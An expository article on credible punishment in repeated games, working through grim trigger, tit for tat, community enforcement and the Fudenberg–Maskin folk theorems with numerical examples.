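# Credible non-monetary punishment in repeated games

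## Repeated games and the test a punishment must pass

In game theory, a repeated game is a model of players who face the same situation repeatedly and can see what everyone did before. Examples include firms that set prices every month and states that trade under one treaty for years. Each player can respond tomorrow to what another did today, and the prospect of that response may hold them to an arrangement they would break if they met only once. Often the response is a punishment that consists only of moves in the game itself, as when firms cut their prices or states raise their tariffs. Such a punishment tends to hurt the players who inflict it as well as the cheater, so they may not go through with it, and a player who expects them to give up may have no reason to cooperate.

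### The stage game and its repetition

The game that the players repeat is the *stage game*. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes, gives it these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
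| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium* of the stage game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

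Repeating the dilemma a known number of times does not produce cooperation. Both players defect in the last period because nobody can punish them afterward. Since their choices in the second-to-last period cannot change that outcome, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This reasoning fails for some stage games with several equilibria, but the theory of punishment mostly concerns games with no known end.

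In such games a player weighs later payoffs by a *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one period away counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff two periods away counts δ² times as much, and so on. A patient player has a δ near 1. Benoît and Krishna (1996) point out in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that δ can also represent the probability that the game continues for another period. The players may then be certain that the game will end some day, as long as they never know that the current period is the last.

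To compare a whole stream of payoffs x₀, x₁, x₂, … with a single period's payoff, game theorists use the *average payoff*:

(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …)

The weights 1, δ, δ², … add up to 1/(1 − δ), so multiplying the weighted sum by 1 − δ gives a player who gets 2 in every period an average payoff of exactly 2. Nearly every calculation about punishment uses the fact that the average payoff equals (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the average payoff from tomorrow on. With δ = 0.8, a player who gets 3 today and 1 in every later period averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

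The *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the dilemma, the best reply to C earns 3 and the best reply to D earns 1, so the minmax payoff is 1. Ray shows that no equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less, because a player who knows the others' strategies knows what they will do after every history and can get at least the minmax payoff each period by making the best reply. In this dilemma, the minmax payoff is also what each player gets in the stage game's equilibrium. In many other games, such as those in which firms compete over quantities, an equilibrium of the stage game gives everyone more than the minmax payoff.

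### Punishing through play and through payment

A cheater could also pay a fine. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) distinguishes external enforcement, in which a third party such as a court compels payment, from self-enforcement, in which the parties' own later conduct gives each a reason to comply. Without a court, a cheater has reason to pay a fine only if refusing would lead to a worse punishment.

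Goldluecke and Kranz (2010), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, work out how large such a fine can be. Suppose a player who pays can look forward to an average payoff of u from the next period on, and a player who refuses can look forward to v. Paying a sum p costs (1 − δ)p in average terms, while refusing costs δ(u − v). The player will therefore pay only if

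p ≤ (u − v) × δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.8, u = 2 and v = 1, the limit is 4. In the equilibria that Goldluecke and Kranz construct, v is low because the players answer a refusal with one period of actions chosen to punish, then go back to normal. The fine therefore depends on punishment through play. Courts are partly similar, since their officers also need reasons to act, and Watson remarks in a footnote that at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement. Models of a single relationship leave out the court's incentives.

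### Threats that nobody would carry out

A *strategy* in a repeated game specifies an action for every history the player might face. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weak requirement for threats. If a threat works, nobody cheats, so the players never have to carry it out, and what their strategies prescribe after cheating doesn't affect their actual payoffs. Farrell and Maskin (1989) therefore observe in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that the threats in a Nash equilibrium need only be "sufficiently dire".

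Threats of severe punishment can sustain a wide range of payoffs in a repeated game. The Nash *folk theorem* got its name because game theorists knew some version of it well before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any payoffs that the players can achieve together and that give each of them more than the minmax payoff, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has exactly these average payoffs if the players are patient enough.

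In the short proof, everyone plays their part until somebody deviates, and the others then minmax the deviator forever. Modica (2025) shows in *Notes for Repeated Games* that a one-period gain of γ does not outweigh a loss of ε in every later period if the discount factor δ is at least γ/(γ + ε). This threshold is below 1 however large the gain or small the loss.

The proof never asks how the punishers fare. Modica gives a game in which they fare badly:

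| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 6, 6 | 0, −1 |
| **Player 1: D** | 7, 1 | 0, −1 |

Suppose the players agree to play U and L, which gives each of them 6. Player 2 can't gain by deviating, but player 1 can get 7 by switching to D. Player 2's harshest punishment is R, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 whatever player 1 does. If player 2 threatens to play R forever after a deviation, player 1 can't profit by cheating as long as δ is at least 1/7, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium even when the players are quite impatient.

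Now suppose player 1 cheats anyway. If player 2 keeps to the plan, player 2 gets −1 in every period from then on. Going back to L would give player 2 at least 1 in each period, so player 2 would do better to give in, and player 1 could then go on collecting 7. If player 1 can work this out, player 1 has no reason to fear the threat. A threat must therefore be credible even though nobody carries it out when it works, because it deters cheating only if the would-be cheater expects the others to follow through.

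*Subgame perfection* rules out such threats. A subgame is what remains of the game after some history, and strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that should never arise. When players come to carry out a threat, as Farrell and Maskin put it, "no single player would unilaterally wish to back out". Permanent minmaxing meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma because it is just mutual defection, which is a stage-game equilibrium, and repeating a stage-game equilibrium is always subgame perfect. James Friedman built a well-known theorem on this fact in 1971.

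### Checking one deviation at a time

The *one-shot deviation principle* makes subgame perfection much easier to verify. Strategies in a discounted repeated game are subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by deviating once and then returning to their strategy. Without this principle, we would also have to check deviations spanning many periods after each of infinitely many histories.

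One direction is obvious, because a plan that no deviation can beat cannot be beaten by a single deviation. LSE's *Repeated Games*, a lecture summary for a course in game theory, explains the other by removing deviations from a profitable scheme, starting with the last. Suppose a scheme with finitely many deviations beats the prescribed plan, and the player replaces the last deviation with the prescribed action. If this makes the player worse off, that deviation was profitable on its own, with the player following the plan afterwards. If it doesn't, the shorter scheme still beats the plan, and its last deviation can be removed in the same way. Because the number of deviations is finite, the process must end in a single profitable deviation.

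A scheme with infinitely many departures has no last departure to start from. Let g be the scheme's total gain. Because future payoffs are discounted, there is a date after which any change in play alters the total payoff by less than g/2. Restoring the prescribed actions from that date on leaves a scheme with only finitely many departures and a gain of at least g/2.

Without discounting, the principle can fail. In LSE's example, one person chooses a or b in every period forever and earns 1 for choosing a infinitely often, 0 otherwise. Always choosing b earns 0, yet no single switch to a improves on it.

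### The two constraints

In one simple kind of punishment, a player who disobeys goes back to the first period of the punishment. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed how much fixed punishments that restart in this way can achieve. Let P be the player's average payoff from the start of the punishment, including whatever follows it, such as a return to cooperation. Let d be the *best deviation payoff*, the most the player can get in one period by departing from the prescribed actions while the others keep to theirs. The value of d depends on the prescribed actions. In the dilemma, it is 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

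By the one-shot deviation principle, the player has two temptations to consider. During cooperation, a deviation brings d today and the punishment from tomorrow. Cooperation is safe if

average payoff from cooperating ≥ (1 − δ)d + δP.

During the punishment, obeying brings P, while disobeying brings d today and the same punishment, from its start, tomorrow. The first period of the punishment is safe if

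P ≥ (1 − δ)d + δP.

Subtract δP from both sides, divide by 1 − δ, and what remains is

**P ≥ d.**

The discount factor no longer appears directly in the test, though P usually depends on it. If the punishment repeats the same harsh actions for several periods before something better, the player is most tempted to disobey in the first period. As Farrell and Maskin note, the reward gets closer with each period served, so the player has increasingly more to lose by starting again. If the actions change during the punishment, it needs a separate check wherever d is larger.

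The two constraints limit P from opposite sides. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, cooperation is safe if 2 ≥ 0.2 × 3 + 0.8P, that is, if P is at most 1.75. A punishment that consists of mutual defection is safe if P is at least 1. Any P from 1 to 1.75 therefore meets both constraints. One period of defection followed by renewed cooperation gives P = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, which is slightly too mild to deter defection. Two periods give P = 1.64, which is low enough to sustain cooperation.

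The condition P ≥ d requires that a deviation not raise the player's long-run payoff. Disobedience can still bring an immediate benefit, and often does. A punishment may prescribe an action that earns the player 0 today when another would earn 1, and still be credible, because taking the 1 postpones the better payoffs that come later. One deviation changes the player's average payoff by (1 − δ)(d − P), so the player loses by disobeying if P > d and gains if P < d. If P = d, a player who disobeys gets d today and an average of d from tomorrow, which is the same average as from obeying. Equilibrium requires only that the player not gain by deviating, so indifference is enough.

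The harshest credible punishment for a given profile of actions therefore has P = d, provided that disobedience restarts the punishment. A lower P would relax the cooperation constraint and so deter more cheating, but if P were below d, the player would disobey and take d. A harsher follow-up could hold P below d for a while, but the players would have to find that follow-up credible too. Since d depends on what the others do and not on the player's own prescribed action, the others make it as small as possible by minmaxing the player, and d then equals the minmax payoff. A punishment that combines minmaxing with P = d holds the player to the lowest payoff that any equilibrium allows.

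Ray works through such a case, taken from a textbook by Martin Osborne. The players normally get 2 each. After a deviation, both switch for two periods to actions that give them 0, then return to normal, and any disobedience restarts the two periods. The best reply to the harsh action yields 1, which is also the minmax payoff. So P = 2δ² and d = 1, and the punishment is credible if δ is at least √½, about 0.71, where P equals the minmax payoff. At δ = 0.6, P is 0.72 and a player does better by refusing to take part. At δ = 0.8, P is 1.28 and the player obeys. If the punishment could be taken for granted, a δ of about 0.37 would be enough to prevent deviations from the normal phase, so players need more patience to carry out the punishment than to be deterred by it.

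When punishments must last a whole number of periods, they may not achieve equality exactly. At a discount factor just above √½, two periods are a little too mild and three would be too harsh to obey. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin 1990) solves this with a public lottery. After each punishment period, a random draw that everyone sees decides whether the punishment ends, with the odds set so that the punished player's average payoff is exactly the minmax payoff. In Goldluecke and Kranz's model, money also achieves equality. If everyone can see everyone's actions, the lowest punishment payoff that a given punishment profile can impose equals the player's best deviation payoff.

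The punishers must pass the test too. Each has a payoff from taking part, a best deviation, and a punishment for refusing. In Modica's game, player 2 gets −1 from playing R forever and at least 1 from deviating, so restarting the punishment cannot make P ≥ d hold at any δ. No other threat can either, because player 1 cannot hold player 2 below the minmax payoff of 1, which is still better than punishing forever. Fudenberg and Maskin describe this as the general difficulty that minmaxing an opponent may leave a player worse off than being minmaxed. A player in that position will punish only for a limited time, and only if something better follows.

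## Grim trigger: defecting forever after one defection

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, extended the credible threat of permanent mutual defection from the repeated prisoner's dilemma to other infinitely repeated games, or supergames. The players cooperate until somebody deviates, and from then on they all play a stage-game equilibrium, whatever happens. Game theorists call this *Nash reversion*, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is called *grim trigger*. A single defection triggers the punishment, and the strategy is grim because it offers no forgiveness (Game Theory 101, *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Robert Axelrod calls the same strategy "Friedman" in *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

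### Friedman's theorem

Suppose one way of playing the stage game gives every player a higher payoff than a particular Nash equilibrium of that game. By Friedman's theorem, players who are patient enough can then keep playing that way in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game.

The proof checks the two constraints in turn. Let v be a player's payoff from cooperating, y the payoff in the stage-game equilibrium, and d the best deviation payoff. A cheater gets d once and y ever after, so cheating does not pay if

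v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δy,

which is the same as

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − y).

Since v is larger than y, the fraction is below 1, and players who are patient enough meet the condition. During the punishment, the players repeat the stage-game equilibrium no matter what anyone does. A deviation therefore cannot change future play, and it cannot raise today's payoff because no player can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin remark in a footnote that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but the strategies also meet the stricter requirement of subgame perfection.

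In the prisoner's dilemma, v is 2, y is 1 and d is 3, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/2. Once the punishment has begun, P and d are both 1, which is enough to pass the test. The player strictly prefers to defect, because defecting earns 1 today, while cooperating would earn 0 and would not change later play. Players therefore carry out the punishment without needing a second threat.

No punishment in this game can be harsher than grim trigger, since the payoff of 1 is also the minmax payoff. Players too impatient to cooperate under grim trigger therefore cannot cooperate under any other strategy. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the dilemma in which players with a δ below 1/2 defect in every period of every equilibrium, and many other equilibria appear once δ reaches 1/2.

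Whether grim trigger is subgame perfect depends on whose defections trigger the punishment. Ray lists one version in which each player reacts only to the other's defections. Suppose both players use it and player 1 defects once. Player 2 will defect from then on. But player 1 has so far seen only cooperation from player 2, so the strategy requires player 1 to cooperate in the next period, which earns 0 when defecting would earn 1. This version is therefore not subgame perfect. In the version that works, players defect after anyone's defection, including their own.

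Nash reversion is also as harsh as possible when firms compete on price. In Ray's example, n firms have the same constant unit cost, customers buy from the cheapest, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the market. No firm makes a profit in the stage game's equilibrium. If the firms collude on a higher price, each gets 1/n of the collusive profit in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of that profit once and nothing afterwards, so collusion holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. For a given number of firms, it is the same for every collusive price up to the monopoly price.

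### Shorter punishments and tit for tat

The players in the dilemma could also defect for k periods after a defection and then go back to cooperating. A cheater gains 1 today and loses 1 in each of the next k periods, so the threat deters if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

One period of defection is never enough, because a loss of 1 tomorrow matters less than a gain of 1 today. Two periods are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, three if it is at least 0.54, and four if it is at least 0.52. A long punishment therefore lowers the required δ only slightly compared with a short one. All of these punishments are credible for the same reason as grim trigger, as long as nothing the players do during the punishment can change the date when they return to cooperation.

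Permanent punishment is worth using only when the players' δ is close to 1/2. At δ = 0.8, two periods of punishment are enough to deter defection, and the players' discounted average payoff after a defection is 1.64, compared with 1 under grim trigger.

*Tit for tat* is a better-known way of forgiving. A player who uses it cooperates in the first period and afterwards copies what the other did in the period before. If both use it and one defects once, they take turns defecting from then on. The player whose turn comes first gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which averages 3/(1 + δ), and the other averages 3δ/(1 + δ). What a player should do next depends only on the last period, so there are four cases to check:

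| Last period | Tit for tat prescribes | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from deviating once | Obeying is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C | 2 | 3/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Only the other defected | D | 3/(1 + δ) | 2 | δ ≤ 1/2 |
| Only this player defected | C | 3δ/(1 + δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Both defected | D | 1 | 3δ/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/2 |

Tit for tat is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2. At lower values, a player gains by cheating. At higher values, a player who has just been cheated does better to forgive, because retaliation starts the alternation while forgiveness restores cooperation at once. At δ = 0.8, retaliating yields 1.67 and forgiving yields 2. Two players who use tit for tat are in a Nash equilibrium at any δ of 1/2 or more, but above 1/2 they would not carry out the threat that sustains their cooperation. The exception at 1/2 depends on the payoffs. If a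 lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, tit for tat would not be subgame perfect at any discount factor.

### Games with a last period

In the dilemma, cooperation unravels from a known last period because the stage game has only one equilibrium. If a stage game has several, the players can let their earlier conduct decide which of them they play at the end. Ray gives an example with three actions:

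| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: E** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-period game, both playing D is an equilibrium, as is both playing E. Both playing C is not an equilibrium because either player could get 6 by switching to E. If the game lasts two periods, the players can plan to start with C, then play D if both kept to the plan and E if either did not. Keeping to the plan is worth 5 + 4δ and cheating is worth at most 6 + δ, so the players cooperate in the first period if δ is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because E is a best response to E. The players cannot sustain C in the second period because there is no later period in which to punish cheating.

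In a long finitely repeated game, the loss of cooperation at the end has little effect on average payoffs. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that, under weak conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a long enough game can come arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that are feasible and above the minmax. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains that the players reserve some periods at the end, in which they play good equilibria if no one has deviated and the deviator's worst equilibrium if someone has. Earlier in the game, they can use the same punishments as in an infinitely repeated game. The number of reserved periods does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long game they have almost no effect on the average.

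The original theorem requires each player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. Smith shows that a weaker condition is enough, using a game in which only player 3 has two. The threat of a bad ending can make player 3 take an unattractive action for some periods before the end. During those periods, players 1 and 2 face a different game, whose equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 2. This can be used to threaten player 2, and players 2 and 3 together can then threaten player 1. Without discounting, the game must last at least 5 periods for player 2 to have more than one equilibrium payoff, and at least 19 for player 1. If no such chain of threats can reach a player, that player gets the stage-game equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium, however long the finite game lasts.

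Cooperation can also unravel in an infinite game. In their later synthesis of the folk theorems, Benoît and Krishna let the discount factor fall over time towards 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets x. If x is 4, Friedman's formula gives a threshold of exactly 1/2, so cooperation is possible. If x is 5, the threshold is 3/5, and from some date on the players are too impatient to cooperate. That date acts as a last period, so they defect from the beginning.

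Doubt about the other player can also prevent unravelling in a finite game. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy", which here means committed to cooperating until someone deviates and then playing a stage-game equilibrium to the end. If the game is long enough, this small chance sustains any payoffs that Friedman's theorem covers.

### Strangers who change partners

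Grim trigger seems to require that a victim meet the cheater again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, asked whether a community can cooperate when its members change partners and know only what has happened to them. In the simplest version, members play a prisoner's dilemma each period with a randomly drawn partner and cannot recognise past partners. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1, and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g, and the victim loses l.

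In Kandori's *contagion strategy*, players cooperate until someone defects in one of their matches, and then defect against everyone forever. A single defection spreads through the community until it reaches the cheater's future partners. Patient players will not defect first if they can rely on everyone to spread the defection.

The victim of a defection may do better by delaying the punishment. Suppose there are four players, with δ = 0.9 and both g and l equal to 0.1. One player cheats another in the first period, and the other two don't notice. In the second period, there is a two-in-three chance that the victim meets one of these two while the cheater meets the other and sets that player defecting. If the victim defects as well, everybody defects from then on, and the victim gets 1.1 in all. If the victim cooperates for this one period, one innocent player is left. The victim then gets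 1 now and has a one-in-three chance of meeting that player next period and taking 1.1, which is worth 0.33 today, for a larger total of 1.33. There is also a one-in-three chance that the victim meets the cheater in the second period and loses 0.1 by cooperating, but this is too small to outweigh the gain. The threat of immediate punishment would easily deter a cheater who believed it, but a cheater has no reason to believe it because the victim does better by waiting.

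Kandori's remedy is a large loss, l, from cooperating with a defector. In this example, the victim will pass the defection on if l is at least 0.46. In a larger community, the victim is less likely to meet the cheater again, so l may have to be much larger. Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, show that in a group of N players an l of N − 2 is always enough. For 20 players, that means a loss 18 times as large as the gain from mutual cooperation. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, calls the losses that Kandori's theorem requires in very large groups implausible.

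*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) makes the punishment milder than permanent defection. After every period, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. Making this amnesty more likely weakens the threat against cheaters, but it also reduces what a victim can gain by slowing the spread of defection.

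As Pei explains, if players are patient enough, the odds that the punishment continues can always be set so that a player who has seen no defection is just indifferent between cooperating and cheating. A player who has seen one knows that others are already defecting. One more defector then does less harm, because some of the people they would reach will hear of the trouble from someone else anyway. Holding back is therefore worth less to this player than to someone who has seen no defection, so this player prefers to defect. In the four-player example, the punishment should continue from one period to the next with a probability of about 0.23. A victim who holds back against an innocent player then gives up 0.1 today for a future benefit worth only about 0.08.

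Ellison also showed that the random number is not necessary. The players divide the periods among several separate games played in rotation, and someone who sees a defection in one game defects forever in that game only. With 14 games and δ = 0.9, each game is played every fourteenth period, so a payoff in its next round is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, of the same payoff now. This makes the players as impatient within each game as a likely amnesty would, so permanent punishment becomes credible.

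This calendar, which may seem artificial, arises naturally in a setting that Camera and Gioffré study. Pairs stay together for a fixed number of periods, T, before being randomly rematched, much as consultants move from project to project. A player whose partner defects in, say, the second period of a partnership defects for the rest of it, and then defects in the second period of every later partnership. If a new partner also defects in that period, the two cooperate in all the others. Cooperation is most vulnerable in the last period of a partnership, since only the community can punish a defection then.

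Longer partnerships make players more willing to carry out the punishment, but they also make it a weaker deterrent. When partnerships last T periods, the minimum δ for cooperation is the threshold for one-period meetings raised to the power 1/T. In the four-player example, one-period meetings support cooperation if δ is between about 0.21 and 0.41, and players more patient than that would refuse to spread defection. With partnerships of ten periods, the range is about 0.86 to 0.91. For a group of 20 with l = 6 and partnerships of four periods, Camera and Gioffré find that grim trigger fails at every discount factor once g exceeds roughly 0.32, because victims would rather cooperate at the start of a new partnership and defect later. The milder strategy still works for patient players.

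All these schemes rely on the fact that a punisher in the prisoner's dilemma also gains something today by defecting. *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2010) examines markets in which sellers are tempted to cheat but buyers are not. A buyer who has met one bad seller will probably meet an honest one next. Refusing to trust the honest seller brings the buyer no benefit today and spreads distrust, so ordinary contagion fails in a large market. The paper's solution is to delay the punishment. Cheated buyers keep trading as usual until a set date, by which time they expect the cheater to have cheated many others. So many buyers will then be spreading distrust that one more makes little difference. Under this plan, sellers also provide poor quality for a while after that date, so a buyer who stops trusting them gains immediately.

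### Mistakes and the limit on severity

Grim trigger does no harm if nobody ever defects, but people make mistakes. If each of two players defects by accident in 1 percent of periods, the chance that they are still cooperating after 100 periods is about 13 percent. Both would gain by agreeing to forget the accident, so it is unclear why they would go on punishing. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) identifies the same danger in contagion and cites accounts of Somalia in which small transgressions start major feuds.

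Ellison's amnesties repair the damage from occasional accidental defections, since everyone returns to cooperation together. As Ellison acknowledged, they do not help against a player who always defects, because such a player restarts the contagion after every amnesty. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups that may contain such players, under a smoothness assumption about how the number of these players varies. For large groups of strangers, this is a more serious objection than accidents, since it requires only a few people who ignore the incentives.

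Nash reversion also cannot push a player's payoff below what a stage-game equilibrium gives. It therefore cannot deter a player who would earn less under the proposed arrangement than in that equilibrium, and in many games the other players could do much more harm than it inflicts. Ray gives an example, taken from Abreu, in which two firms each earn 10 if they restrict output and 7 in the stage game's equilibrium. A firm that cheats earns 15 once, so Nash reversion deters cheating only if δ is at least 5/8. A credible punishment that held a cheater to the minmax payoff of 0 would deter cheating at any δ of 1/3 or more.

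## Holding a deviator to the minimum when punishing hurts the punisher

The players can hold a cheater to the minmax payoff only if the punishers are willing to bear the cost. Fudenberg and Maskin use a two-player game in which this cost is especially high:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1: D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In this game, C is the best reply to either action, and both players get their highest possible payoff when both choose it, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. A player who chooses D holds the other to at most 0, the minmax payoff, but gets −2 if the other replies with C. The punisher then gets 3 less than under mutual C, and the other player gets 1 less.

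According to the folk theorem, patient players can sustain any average payoff above 0 in this game, including averages well below 1. An equilibrium that pays a player little is useful as a threat, though players would hardly choose it for its own sake. Suppose a public random draw at the start of each period tells both players to choose C with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4. Each then averages 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2. When the draw calls for D, a player can cheat by choosing C, which pays 0 instead of −1. Nash reversion cannot deter this because the stage game's only equilibrium is mutual C, which would pay the cheater 1 in every later period.

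### Punishing those who fail to punish

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley solved the problem in 1976 for players who do not discount the future, and Ariel Rubinstein did so independently. *War and Peace*, Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), explains the idea with a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena can divide evenly, which gives each of them 10, or greedily, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin can accept her division or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If Rowena has been greedy, Colin punishes her until her deviation has become unprofitable. Punishing hurts Colin too, so Rowena threatens to punish him by dividing greedily if he doesn't do it. Anyone who fails to carry out a punishment at any later stage is punished in turn.

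Aumann believes that much of society depends on people punishing others because they fear being punished if they don't. For example, a driver stopped for speeding does not offer the police officer a bribe, because the officer might report it. The officer would not accept a bribe, because the driver might report the officer for taking it. The driver would do so for fear that the officer would otherwise report the driver for keeping quiet.

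Players who don't discount need another way to compare endless streams of payoffs. Aumann and Shapley used the long-run average, which a finite punishment can't change, so punishing for a while doesn't lower the punisher's payoff. Rubinstein also considered the *overtaking criterion*, under which a player prefers the stream whose running total eventually stays ahead. The punisher's losses during a finite punishment then matter, so the threats have to escalate.

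In Fudenberg and Maskin's game, suppose player 1 cheats and gains 1. Player 2 responds by choosing D for some periods, while player 1 replies with C and gets 0 instead of the agreed average of 1/2. Three periods are enough to leave player 1 worse off for having cheated. But player 2 gets −2 in each of them, which is 2.5 below the agreed average. Player 2 will do this only if refusing would lead to a larger loss. Since a punished player loses just 0.5 per period, the punishment for refusing must last 17 periods. Player 1 has to inflict that punishment, and will do so only under threat of one lasting 87 periods, which must itself be enforced by the threat of one lasting 437. Each punishment is about five times as long as the one it enforces, because the punisher loses five times as much per period as the punished player. If nobody discounts, the players can extend this sequence forever.

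### Why escalation fails under discounting

With a discount factor below 1, even an endless punishment has a limited weight. At δ = 0.99, a player who gets 0 instead of 1/2 in every period from now on loses the equivalent of only 50 today. The cost of inflicting a long punishment can easily exceed this. The table gives the shortest punishment at each level that makes disobedience unprofitable in the example:

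| Punishment | Who inflicts it | No discounting | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For cheating | Player 2 | 3 periods | 3 | 3 |
| For not inflicting the one above | Player 1 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| For not inflicting the one above | Player 2 | 87 | 90 | 187 |
| For not inflicting the one above | Player 1 | 437 | 566 | None is long enough |
| For not inflicting the one above | Player 2 | 2,187 | None is long enough | |

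At δ = 0.99, the sequence breaks down when player 2 has to punish for 187 periods. Player 2 would lose about 212 in present value by doing so, more than four times what any punishment by player 1 could take away. Player 2 would average −1.62 by punishing, and can always get at least 0 by refusing. The threat of 187 periods is therefore not credible, so player 1 has no reason to carry out the 18-period punishment. Player 2 then has no reason to carry out the three-period one, and player 1 can cheat without being punished.

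More patience only delays the breakdown. At δ = 0.999, future payoffs carry ten times as much total weight, but the players gain only one more level. At δ = 0.9, player 2 would refuse to carry out even the first punishment, because three periods at −2 followed by a return to the agreed plan average −0.18. Fudenberg and Maskin show that each further level requires a higher discount factor and that these requirements approach 1, so no discount factor below 1 can meet them all.

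### Both players minmax each other

In Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy for two players, the cheater takes part in the punishment. After any deviation, both players choose D for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed plan. If either player does anything else during the punishment, it starts over.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the punishment lasts three periods. Each player gets −1 in those periods and averages 1/2 afterwards, so

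P = (1 − 0.9³) × (−1) + 0.9³ × 1/2 ≈ 0.09.

The best deviation payoff d is 0, since a player who switches to C while the other chooses D gets 0. P is slightly above 0, so the punishment satisfies P ≥ d. A fourth period would lower P to about −0.02, and the players would refuse to take part.

The punishment also deters cheating. When the draw calls for D, a player who obeys gets −1 today and averages 1/2 from tomorrow, for an overall average of 0.35. A player who cheats gets 0 today and faces P tomorrow, for an overall average of about 0.08. One period of mutual punishment would be enough whenever δ is at least 2/3. Below 2/3, no punishment could make the plan work, because a player told to choose D would average less than the minmax payoff by obeying.

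If the cheater also chooses D, the punisher gets −1 per period instead of −2, and a punisher who gives up gets only 0 that period instead of 1. The same threat, to restart the punishment, also applies to a cheater, to a punisher who gives up, and to anyone who disrupts the punishment a second or third time, so it replaces the escalating sequence.

Rowena and Colin can use the same method. After she has been greedy, she continues to divide greedily while he punishes, so both get 0. At δ = 0.95, they need 13 such periods to deter her. Each averages about 5.1 from the start of the punishment. Colin could get 1 by accepting a greedy division for one period, and Rowena would gain nothing by changing her action, so both prefer to complete the punishment.

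Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this works in every two-player game. With two players, every payoff that patient players can get under the Nash folk theorem is therefore also possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The punishment must be long enough to deter cheating but short enough to leave each player with an average payoff above the minmax. If the players are patient, each added period lowers the average only slightly, so some length meets both conditions. Because the players minmax each other, P is then above d.

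Under the theorem, some δ below 1 is high enough, but it may be very close to 1. In the example, an agreed average of 1/2 requires a δ of 2/3, but an average of 0.01 requires about 0.99. In their later paper, Fudenberg and Maskin give conditions under which the Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria of a discounted game have the same payoffs whenever δ is above a certain level, and they show how to calculate that level. Above it, the players can achieve any Nash equilibrium payoff using only credible threats.

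### Three players who share one payoff

Three players may be unable to minmax one another at the same time. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's games, three players each choose between two options. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same option, and 0 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to 0 by choosing differently from each other, because player 1 cannot match both. The same is true for the other players, so everyone's minmax payoff is 0. But minmaxing all three at once would require every pair to choose differently, which is impossible with only two options.

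Other punishments do no better, because Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game gives a payoff below 1/4, at any discount factor below 1. Each player chooses the first option with some probability, and at least two of these three probabilities must be both at least 1/2 or both at most 1/2. If players 2 and 3 each choose the first option with probability at least 1/2, player 1 can choose it too and match both of them with probability at least 1/4. The other cases work the same way, so some player always has a best deviation payoff of at least 1/4.

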